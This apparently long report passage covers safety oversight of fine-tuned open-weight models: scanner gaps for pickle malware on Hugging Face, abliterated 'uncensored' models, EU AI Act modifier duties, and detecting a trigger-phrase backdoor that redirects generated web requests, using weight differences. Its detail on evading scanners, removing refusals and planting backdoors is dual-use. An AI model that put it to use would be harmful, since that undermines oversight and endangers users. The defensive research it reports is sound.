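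All of these systems evaluate text, so they have some of the same blind spots as a post-tuning test. A classifier may classify an exchange in one of the secret codes from the auditing study as mere gibberish or poetry. One trained to detect violence and hate won't flag a security hole in code. Searching for patterns also takes time, and the model may already have given many of the answers that make up a pattern before it is found.

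### After the weights are downloaded

Monitoring works because every prompt passes through the provider's computers. If a customer downloads the weights and runs the model on its own machines, the provider can't see or filter the prompts and answers, and suspending the account wouldn't stop the customer from using the model. A company that runs a downloaded model can set up its own monitoring, but someone who downloaded it to do harm won't.

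The developer still has its terms of use. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated July 15, applies to the weights the company releases and to "any modified version", so it covers fine-tunes of Inkling. It forbids many uses, including building weapons with mass-casualty potential, writing malicious code and running scams. Users may not disable or remove safety measures in the model, which seems to rule out training it to stop refusing. They are responsible for following the policy and for anyone who uses the model through their products.

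The policy contains no procedure for detecting violations. It ends with an email address for reporting incidents, so enforcement depends on somebody noticing a violation, connecting it to the model and writing in.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) acknowledges that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests that are indirect or phrased as role-play. It advises developers to add filters, limits on the number of requests, and monitoring, and mentions Llama Guard, a model that classifies prompts and answers, as a compatible filter. These precautions are sensible for a company with customers to protect, but they are optional, and a user running the model privately can leave them out.

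Even a model's terms of use can get lost when people copy its weights. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows people to modify and redistribute the files. In July 2026, someone unconnected with the company uploaded a copy of the weights to Hugging Face under that licence alone. The copy's description mentions the company's acceptable use policy but doesn't make it a condition of downloading, using or modifying the model. It leaves open whether a user might have a separate agreement with the company. The policy itself is written to bind anyone who downloads or uses the weights. A lawyer might have to decide whether that includes someone who fine-tunes the copy and has never seen the policy.

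## Scanning model files for malicious code on model hubs

A model hub has a model's files, but not its training examples or a record of how people use their downloads. Hugging Face, the most widely used hub, runs every uploaded file through several scanners, which mostly look for code that could attack the computer of anyone who opens the file.

Model hubs hold far too many files to check by hand. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026, each an online folder that holds a model's files and their history. Cisco, the networking company that supplies one of the scanners, had earlier reported nearly 1.9 million models, with a new one arriving every seven seconds on average.

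### How a file of weights can contain code

A pickle file stores instructions for rebuilding data rather than the finished data, and Python carries them out in order when it loads the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* shows a short piece of text saved as five instructions. The first two give the version of the format and the size of the contents, the third supplies the text, the fourth keeps it available for later instructions, and the fifth ends the loading.

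More complicated data needs more powerful instructions. Some fetch a function by name from the Python software on the user's computer, and others call that function with values from the file. A normal model file uses them for tasks such as assembling a matrix from raw numbers. But a file can also use them to call other functions, including the one that runs any text as Python code. In Hugging Face's demonstration, a modified file prints a taunt and then returns the original data. A real attacker could steal passwords instead, and the victim would still get a working model.

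Pickle became common because PyTorch, a popular program for training models, uses it by default to save weights. Hugging Face developed safetensors as a replacement that contains no instructions for a computer to run. Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* describes a file in three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header lists each matrix's name, number format, dimensions, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is the numbers in the matrices.

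For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix stored at two bytes per number, the header would give those dimensions and, if the matrix came first, a start position of 0 and an end position of 33,554,432. The loading software reads the bytes between those positions into memory and never calls a function named in the file. The listed matrices must also cover every byte after the header, which leaves no gap where someone could hide a second file.

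The security firm Trail of Bits has audited the safetensors format, according to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that the format is now the default on the hub. But a repository usually contains other files, such as settings and sometimes Python code that the model needs, and safetensors doesn't make those safe. Many people also still share pickle files.

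### What the scanners look for

Scanning starts whenever someone adds or changes a file. The table draws on Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* and *Secrets Scanning* pages, and on two pages titled *Third-party scanner*, one for each of the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malware, announced the latest addition in October 2025.

| Scanner | What it reads | What it looks for | What a visitor sees |
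|---|---|---|---|
| ClamAV, from Cisco | Every public file | Known malware, and dangerous code in some model files | An "ok" or "infected" badge |
| Pickle import scan | Pickle files | The functions the file would fetch | A list of them, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Files in public repositories | Ways to run code from pickle, Keras and other formats | An alert and a link to a report |
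| JFrog | Model files and their settings files | Code that would do something malicious | The result, with an explanation |
| VirusTotal | Model files, data sets and related files | Malware | The result and a link to a public report |
| TruffleHog | Each set of changes | Passwords and access keys left in the files | Nothing; the owner gets an email |

Hugging Face warns in its guide to pickle files that ClamAV doesn't detect attacks that use them. The warning seems out of date, since Cisco has updated ClamAV to find dangerous code in two common types of model file, .pt and .pkl.

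The pickle import scan reads a file's instructions without running them. It compares the functions named in them with lists of safe and unsafe functions, which Hugging Face maintains "in a best-effort manner." Hugging Face says the scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that users are responsible for checking whether a file is safe.

A function's name is often weak evidence that a file is malicious. Malware can use Python's getattr, which fetches a named part of an object, but so do ordinary image-recognition models. Protect AI treats any code that could run as suspicious, however innocent it looks, because attackers can disguise what code does. JFrog instead extracts the code and tries to work out what it would do, so that it can clear the harmless cases.

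TruffleHog protects the uploader, who may have left a working password in a file by mistake. It tries each password or key it finds, and the owner gets an email only if one works. Even so, Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reported 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 of the hub's public data sets. That figure comes from the company behind TruffleHog and covers data sets, not models.

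### How often they are wrong

Most of the published figures come from companies that sell scanners. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories by April 1, 2025, and had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models. Protect AI counts code that could run whether or not it would do harm, so some of these models may be harmless. The company doesn't estimate how many.

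JFrog (2025), which had a competing scanner to promote, reported that more than 96% of the models marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning were false positives. It also advertised that its own scanner eliminates 96% of the false positives from the hub's existing scanners. If 1,000 models are marked "unsafe", the first claim means that at least 960 of them are harmless. The second means that JFrog's scanner would clear about 920 of those 960 and still flag about 40. Both figures come from JFrog's own analysis.

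JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models with the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. The company argued that people learn to ignore a label they see that often, which seems likely.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares scanners on 252 clean files and 84 malicious ones, and its error counts come from outside the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses. PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face helped develop, wrongly flagged 16 clean files (6%) and missed five malicious ones. Another scanner flagged 91 clean files. The paper's own tool, which runs each file and monitors what the file does, flagged no clean files but missed 37 malicious ones.

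PickleScan's 6% is the share of clean files that get flagged, while JFrog's 96% is the share of flagged models that are clean, so the two figures are compatible. Suppose 200 out of 100,000 pickle files are malicious. With PickleScan's error rates, it would correctly flag about 188 of them and wrongly flag about 6,300 clean files, so 97% of its flags would be wrong. The 200 is invented, but any scanner with a 6% false positive rate will produce mostly false alarms when malicious files are this rare.

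Hugging Face shows the most severe label that any of its scanners gives a file, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025). One scanner can therefore make up for another's miss, but this also adds to the false alarms, because a single mistaken flag overrides every correct result. In the same study, the hub labelled dangerous files "Safe" when none of its scanners supported their format. A visitor would naturally assume that "Safe" meant the file had been checked. Malicious files have also got past the scanners outside research tests, CyberScoop reported in *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*.

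### Labels and blocks

According to Hugging Face's documentation, visitors to a repository see a warning when a scanner finds an unsafe file in it. Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file, after which the repository "will appear back as safe." The documentation doesn't mention Hugging Face removing the file if the owner doesn't, or blocking downloads in the meantime. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) calls the warning "a little tag" and says users have little or no protection from malicious files.

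Companies can buy automatic blocking of risky models from Protect AI. JFrog sells a service that stops high-risk models from being downloaded into a company's systems, and Cisco's security products can also block models that may be dangerous.

Hugging Face takes malware down once it knows about it. Düzgün's scan found five malicious models still online, with 2,428 downloads in total. Hugging Face then blocked all five, Dobler reported on November 29 in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* (2026). Earlier that week, the hub had disabled 13 other repositories on the day JFrog says an attacker began uploading them, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The hub had given no warning about at least one of those uploads.

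### A safe file can hold an unsafe model

If the maker of a backdoored coding assistant uploads its weights as a safetensors file, the model passes every scan. ClamAV finds no malware in the file, the import scan has no imports to list, Protect AI and JFrog have no code to analyse, and TruffleHog finds no passwords.

The scanners are working correctly, because they check whether the file is safe to open, and it is. Its header may be identical to that of a harmless fine-tune of the same base model, with the same matrices in the same order. Only the numbers in those matrices differ, and no scanner checks what they make the model do. The safetensors software doesn't check them either, and its documentation notes that a file may contain infinite values, which could make a model useless.

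As a partial exception, Protect AI and JFrog both look for "architectural backdoors" in certain formats, such as ONNX, that store the model's sequence of calculations along with its weights. An attacker can add a branch to that sequence that takes over when the trigger appears. The file records this branch, so a scanner can find it without running the model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights but not the sequence of calculations, so a backdoor made that way adds no branch for a scanner to find.

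An "unsafe" label doesn't mean that a model behaves badly, either. An image-recognition model that behaves well can get the label because its file uses getattr.

### Rules about what a model does

To govern how models behave, Hugging Face relies on a content policy and on people reporting violations. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, last captured the policy in October 2026, when the current version was still dated April 10, 2025 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans illegal content and all sexual material involving minors. Uploaders must also take steps to minimise the risk of people using a model to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, although ConductAtlas's index suggests that this duty applies to users in Australia. Other rules cover non-consensual sexual content and private information, according to ConductAtlas's *Restricted Content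 Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*.

Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that a visitor reports a repository by picking a reason and writing a description, which opens a public discussion. Few people did this in the hub's earlier years. Hugging Face's *Reports on the Hub* (2024) counted 565 reports across 774,384 public repositories of models and data sets, or about one for every 1,370. Users closed most of these reports without help from Hugging Face's staff. This process works for a missing content tag but is unlikely to work for a backdoor, because a user who doesn't know the trigger has nothing to report.

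According to ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, after reviewing a report, Hugging Face can ask the uploader for changes, remove the model from rankings, disable access to it or close the account. It can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which makes visitors click through a notice but, ConductAtlas notes, doesn't verify who they are.

Models that break the rules can stay up for some time. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models explicitly designed to make pornographic images of female celebrities, in breach of the policy. Removing a model from one hub may just move it to another. When the image-model hub Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users copied them to Hugging Face in an organised effort to archive them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of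 Real People*.

Hugging Face is more permissive about language models that no longer refuse harmful requests. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration removes a small part of a model's internal machinery that determines whether it refuses. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a popular abliteration tool, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to generate malicious code or gain unauthorised access to computers, but removing a model's refusals doesn't prove that someone designed it for either purpose.

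In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for cyberattacks. Another abliterated GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still available in November to anyone who accepted certain conditions. The uploader claimed that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other models marketed for attacks also stayed up, and Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one. If Hugging Face bases the decision on what a model is designed for, the model's name and description may well matter more than its weights.

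Open models can do more harm now that they are more capable. Stokel-Walker cites a September 2026 test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

People who upload "uncensored" models are open about what they have done, so those who download them know what to expect. A customer-service model that has lost its refusals by accident comes with no such notice.

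A hub could test how each uploaded model behaves. Hugging Face's security and moderation pages don't describe any such test, or any comparison of an upload's weights with those of its base model, though researchers have proposed both. No other large hub appears to do either. The number of uploads may be less of an obstacle than it seems. At one new model every seven seconds, a ten-minute test of each would keep about 86 machines busy around the clock, although the largest models would need far more hardware than the smallest. The test prompts would probably miss a backdoor, as they do at a fine-tuning service. Hugging Face would also have to decide what to do about thousands of models that failed because of behaviour their uploaders openly advertised.

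## What the EU AI Act requires of those who modify general-purpose models

Services and hubs mostly decide for themselves how much to check. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, could change that. It puts duties on companies that supply AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, and on some of those who modify other people's models. But a modification is likely to trigger these duties only if it is far larger than an ordinary fine-tune.

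### Models, providers and systemic risk

The Act's rules for models apply to general-purpose ones, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. That definition is hard to apply to a particular model, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Training a model with a billion weights on a lot of data takes roughly that many. The rule has exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, even if its training took ten times the threshold.

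The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, whether paid or free. Uploading a model to a hub can count as putting it on the market. The uploader is then the provider, so Hugging Face doesn't become responsible under these rules for the millions of models it hosts. The rules cover only models supplied as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist's upload may fall outside them.

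Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". This means a risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute as having systemic risk.

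### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act says that fine-tuning a general-purpose model can produce a new model, but not when the person who fine-tuned it becomes the new model's provider. The Commission tried to settle this in its guidelines of July 2025. Under these, a downstream modifier (anyone who modifies the model other than the original provider or someone acting on its behalf) becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification used more than a third of the compute (the number of operations) used to train the original model.

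The European Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly and to involve a lot of new data. It made the threshold relative because training a bigger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed threshold would have been stricter for people who modify large models. It conceded that few modifications might reach the threshold at the time and called the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

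The final guidelines make clear that the threshold applies only to downstream modifiers, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares them with an earlier draft. If the original provider trains its model further, the result is legally still the same model, however much compute the provider uses.

Many developers don't publish their training compute. A modifier who doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it uses a substitute:

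- If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

These are usually stricter than the real threshold, because most models in each group took more compute than the minimum.

### How far below the line a fine-tune is

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute with the formula

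C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters, which here means much the same as weights, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Take a model with 8 billion parameters whose developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The threshold for a modifier is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10^23. Now suppose a customer runs a full fine-tune on 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 novels:

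6 × (8 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) = 4.8 × 10^17 FLOP

This is 1/500,000 of the threshold. One H100, a common chip for AI training, would finish the fine-tune in about 16 minutes but would take about 15 years to reach the threshold. These times assume the chip runs at half its peak speed, as in a sample calculation in the guidelines.

The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so it cancels out. A full fine-tune exceeds the threshold only if it processes more than a third as many tokens as the original training did, which here means more than 5 trillion, counting repeated passes over the same data. A LoRA adapter uses less compute than a full fine-tune on the same data.

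If the developer had not disclosed the 15 trillion tokens, the substitute threshold would be about a seventh of the real one. The fine-tune would still use almost 70,000 times less compute than that substitute threshold. A customer of a closed service may not know the number of parameters either, but this hardly matters, because a fine-tune on 10 million tokens would reach the substitute threshold for systemic-risk models only if the model had about 56 quadrillion parameters. The largest models on Tinker have about a trillion.

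### The duties of a modifier who crosses it

A modifier who becomes a provider has the same kinds of duties as other providers, but the Commission limits most of them to the modification.

| Duty | Original provider | Modifier who becomes a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Covers the whole model | Covers the modification |
| Give information to companies that build the model into products | Covers the whole model | Covers the modification |
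| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Covers all the training data | Covers the data used in the modification |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Covers all the training data | Covers the data used in the modification |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | Yes |

Providers of free, open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both documentation duties and don't need a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. A modifier who becomes a provider and publishes the modified model under a suitable licence should qualify for the same exemption.

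None of the duties in the table requires anyone to test whether a model is safe. That requirement appears only for models with systemic risk. If the original model has systemic risk and the modifier crosses the line, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks, with an estimate of the compute. According to the answers to common questions that the European Commission published with the guidelines, providers of such models must also:

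- evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce its systemic risks
- track serious incidents and report them
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and other attacks

The guidelines explain how to limit documentation to a modification, but not how to limit a safety evaluation to it. Limiting the evaluation would be hard because testers can only query the modified model as a whole.

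Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive modifications are counted together. Ten fine-tunes that each use 5% of the original compute would exceed the compute threshold only if they were. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that someone who significantly changes one of those older models after August 2025 seems to have duties for the modified version. The Future of Life Institute's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* raises the problem that this modifier may need information the original provider doesn't have to supply yet.

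The rules for modifiers don't seem to have changed in 2026. The EU amended the Act that July through a law called the Digital Omnibus, but the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, don't include any to these rules. The firm gives two different 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, probably by mistake, since the guidelines it describes have the same 10^23 threshold as those of July 2025. The AI Office, which supervises model providers for the Commission, has since published further answers to questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, under these answers responsibility for a fine-tuned model may depend on how much the model was modified and who has operational control.

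The guidelines aren't binding. They set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but the EU's Court of Justice could interpret it differently.

### Is compute the right measure?

The Future of Life Institute's analysis also criticises the threshold itself. Downstream modifiers may find compute hard to measure, and some modifications that need little compute can greatly affect a model and its risks.

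The first objection isn't very serious for ordinary fine-tunes. As the example shows, someone can be wrong about a model's size by a factor of a thousand and still know that they are below the threshold. Measurement would matter to the few companies that retrain a model on trillions of tokens, but they probably keep records of their compute.

The second objection is much stronger. Qi's team showed that small fine-tunes can weaken a model's refusals, and one of the attacks in the auditing study used only 1,000 examples. If those examples averaged 500 tokens each, training the 8-billion-parameter model on them once would take 2.4 × 10^16 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the threshold. Abliteration can remove a model's refusals without any training in the usual sense, so its training compute may be close to zero.

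In reply, the European Commission argues that a high threshold lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive burden. The argument has some force because a somewhat lower compute threshold could not catch the dangerous fine-tunes and spare most of the others. The parcel firm's fine-tune may use the same number of operations as one that teaches a model to help with bomb-making, so a threshold low enough to catch the bomb-making one would catch nearly every fine-tune on Hugging Face.

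A lower threshold would also do little for safety on its own. Most of the modifiers it brought under the rules would have to describe their training data and write a copyright policy. The parcel firm could do both without discovering that its model had stopped refusing harmful requests. To catch that kind of change, a rule would have to require checks of the model's behaviour or of some reliable sign of it.

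Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider if the model has changed significantly, and compute is only an indication of that. Orrick notes that other criteria could also trigger provider status. In principle, someone who spent a few dollars removing the refusals from a systemic-risk model might therefore become its provider, on the grounds that its systemic risk had changed significantly. But the Commission's answers to common questions present the one-third compute threshold as the deciding condition and don't mention this possibility. The guidelines also give explicit exceptions to the compute threshold for general-purpose models, but none to the threshold for modifiers. The Commission seems unlikely to pursue many small modifiers on this basis.

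### Who answers for a small fine-tune

The guidelines don't directly address who is responsible for what a fine-tuned model does when its modifier falls below the threshold and so isn't a provider. Orrick reads them as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider, even though a small fine-tune can introduce biases and risks that the original model didn't have.

One passage supports that reading, at least for systemic risk. The European Commission puts the extra duties on large-scale modifiers because, it argues, the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such modifications will change the risk. This implies that the provider can be expected to foresee some effects of smaller modifications. A developer that releases the weights of a systemic-risk model should then consider in its risk assessment that people will train the model to stop refusing. Thinking Machines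 Lab did something like this when it fine-tuned Inkling to bring out its worst capabilities before release. Such an assessment tests the base model and doesn't require the developer to find and examine the fine-tunes that others make afterwards.

Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the authorities have assessed as adequate, or by other adequate means. A modifier below the threshold for becoming a provider has no such duties, so the code does not apply to it.

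When a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service, either the customer or the model's original provider could count as having modified it. The European Commission says in a footnote that this must be decided case by case, and that control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when the customer works through an API (a connection between the customer's software and the provider's). OpenAI's customers choose the training examples but never receive the weights. If the Commission decided that OpenAI had modified the model, each customer's fine-tune would be part of the original model's life cycle. For a model with systemic risk, OpenAI would have to keep assessing and reducing risks throughout that life cycle, presumably including those from customers' fine-tunes.

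This is the closest thing in the guidelines to a duty to screen fine-tunes, but it depends on several steps that the Commission hasn't spelled out. It also wouldn't cover every service. For example, Thinking Machines Lab offers other developers' models on Tinker, so it isn't their original provider, and its customers control the training and can often download the result. Either the service or the customer could arguably be the modifier, but neither is likely to become a provider below the one-third threshold.

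The guidelines don't require hubs to screen the models they host. A hub that only hosts other people's models isn't their provider, and uploaders don't have to show the hub any test results. Hubs may have duties under other EU laws, which the guidelines don't cover.

### Rules that depend on use

Some parts of the Act apply no matter how little compute a modifier used, because they concern AI systems, the finished products built with models. If the parcel firm offers its fine-tune to customers as a chatbot, it may be the provider of that system, and would then have to make sure customers know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. A company that fine-tunes a model to rank job applicants will have much heavier duties, because the Act treats many recruitment uses as high-risk. The Digital Omnibus postponed those duties to December 2, 2027, according to Mayer Brown.

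The Omnibus also banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit depictions of identifiable people without their consent. Providers had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and systems that someone puts on the EU market without reasonable safety measures to prevent such output. It is relevant to the deepfake models that journalists found on Hugging Face, many of which are small fine-tunes of image models. But a file of weights on a hub isn't obviously an AI system, since it does nothing until somebody combines it with other software. How far the ban covers such files may depend on how the authorities interpret "AI system".

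### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission couldn't enforce model providers' duties during the first year those duties applied. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, and request changes or a recall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as designed to escalate, starting with requests for information. A provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or withholds information or access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

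The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CADE reported that the office had previously relied mostly on technical discussions with companies and planned to continue them, using its formal powers when discussion wasn't enough. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

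The Commission has all these powers only over providers of general-purpose models, so it can't use them to demand access to a small fine-tune from an uploader who hasn't become a provider, or to fine that uploader for refusing. It could still question the original provider about the base model.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which reproduces the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, the Commission may request access to a model through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check a provider's compliance when the information it already has isn't sufficient. Article 92 doesn't mention weights, but the more detailed rules adopted that July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let the Commission request access to them. It can also request access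 to the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the provider to learn which tests to prepare for.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety.

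Evaluators with access to the weights of both a fine-tuned model and its base could check the fine-tuned model using only the weights. The regulation doesn't prescribe this or any other method of analysis, and it doesn't require providers to examine the weights.

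## Reading the weight change without running the fine-tune

An inspector who has the weights of both a fine-tune and its base model can turn the difference into a list of words. Ideally, the list includes the words the fine-tune has learned to write, even those it writes only after a secret trigger. Researchers have tested this mostly on small models, with backdoors they planted themselves.

### From a weight change to a list of words

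A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the software scores each token in the model's vocabulary. It multiplies the residual stream entry by entry with that token's stored output vector and adds up the results. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

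The inspector takes a matrix whose output goes into the residual stream and subtracts the base weights to get ΔW. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then splits ΔW into a sum of simple pieces, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v is an input direction, u is an output direction and σ is a strength. When the matrix receives an input x, the fine-tuning adds

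ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

to what the base matrix would have produced. The product v·x measures how well the input matches v, so each piece works like a small rule: the more the input resembles v, the more of u the matrix adds.

The change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can have up to 4,096 such pieces, but inspectors usually keep only the strongest. Because each u is a direction in the residual stream, they can score it against the vocabulary just as the software scores the residual stream, and list the highest-scoring tokens. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) used these output directions to monitor a running model, and later methods turn the same directions into words.

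### A toy case

Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers and the vocabulary only three tokens, with these output vectors:

- "test": (1, 0)
- "invalid": (0, 1)
- comma: (0.7, −0.7)

Suppose also that fine-tuning changed one matrix by a single piece of strength 2, with u = (0, 1) and v = (1, 0). Then ΔW = 2uvᵀ, which has rows (0, 0) and (2, 0).

Scoring u against the vocabulary gives 0 for "test", 1 for "invalid" and −0.7 for the comma, so "invalid" comes first on the list. The inspector can then try inputs to find out when the change matters. Some models use the same vectors for reading tokens as for writing them, and in such a model the inspector can try the vector for "test", (1, 0). It matches v exactly, so the change adds 2u = (0, 2) to the residual stream. This raises the score of "invalid" by 2, lowers the comma's by 1.4 and doesn't change the score of "test". If the base model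 scored "test" at 3 and "invalid" at 1.5, the fine-tune would score "invalid" at 3.5, above "test", which would still be at 3.

This small example shows two problems that also occur in real models. A comma as input also raises "invalid", by 1.4, because its vector overlaps with that of "test". Reversing the signs of both u and v gives the same ΔW but puts the comma first on the list and "invalid" last. An inspector therefore has to look at both ends of each list, and can't tell from u alone whether the fine-tuning made a word more or less likely.

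Real lists are also full of irrelevant words, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same directions whatever their training data. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranked every token by how strongly the weight change acts on it, and found a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes. The method therefore looked for tokens that stood out from a set of clean fine-tunes. Running only the base model, it identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in small full fine-tunes.

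### A one-page summary for an AI reviewer

In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) looked for the backdoor's effect instead of its trigger. In the study's hypothetical scenario, a company has commissioned a fine-tune from a supplier. The company has the base weights, the finished weights and a brief, a few sentences on what the fine-tune is supposed to change. An AI model reads the brief and a one-page summary of the weight change, and judges whether the fine-tune does anything else that matters for security.

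The experiments used Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model from Google, which Bulut first trained to write code. The main backdoor redirects web requests. When a prompt contains a trigger phrase such as "the Beech trial", the model writes code that contacts the wrong address, for example billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. Without the phrase, it uses the right address. Nobody can register either address, so these models were harmless, but the same backdoor in a real coding assistant could send a company's data to an attacker.

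A script writes the summary as two tables of 40 rows each. For the first table, the script decomposes the weight change in every layer and scores 2,304 directions against the vocabulary of 262,144 tokens. It favours tokens that are rare in normal answers and don't come up for 30 clean fine-tunes. This table misses a lot because the strongest directions contain only part of the change. In three fine-tunes that Bulut examined, the top 16 directions typically made up less than a fifth of the change to a matrix, measured by its squared size.

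The second table covers less of the model, only the last layer's MLP, but uses the whole weight change there. This MLP is a group of matrices that processes each token separately, and its output goes almost directly into the final scoring. The script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six example tasks and feeds each token's vector to the MLP, first with the base weights and then with the fine-tuned weights. It scores the difference between the two outputs and lists the five tokens that the fine-tuning raises most. This runs one component of the fine-tuned model, but only on single tokens, not on whole passages of text.

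In one backdoored fine-tune, the row for "test" listed "invalid", followed by four variants of it with capitals or a leading space. None of 22 clean fine-tunes raised "invalid" there. The row scored 9.9 for unusualness, which is unremarkable because the top rows for the clean fine-tunes scored between 5.8 and 14.2. The meaning of the words gives the backdoor away. Every address in the example tasks ends in "test", so a model that has become more likely to write "invalid" there may be sending requests somewhere else.

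The summary describes what the fine-tuning does to single tokens, so it may reveal that "invalid" can replace "test", but it can't show what triggers the replacement.

### What the reviewer found

The reviewer was GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Besides the summary, it read the six example tasks and a brief that asked for better web-request code without changing where the requests go. It estimated the probability that the fine-tune did something relevant to security that the brief didn't cover, and any estimate above 50% counted as a flag. Bulut fixed the instructions, the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set.

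The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored full fine-tunes, or 85%, and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean ones, or 2.2%. It caught fewer backdoors when less of the training data was poisoned, finding 15 of 16 at 22%, 14 of 15 at 11% and 11 of 16 at 4%. Bulut didn't test lower shares, which an attacker might prefer.

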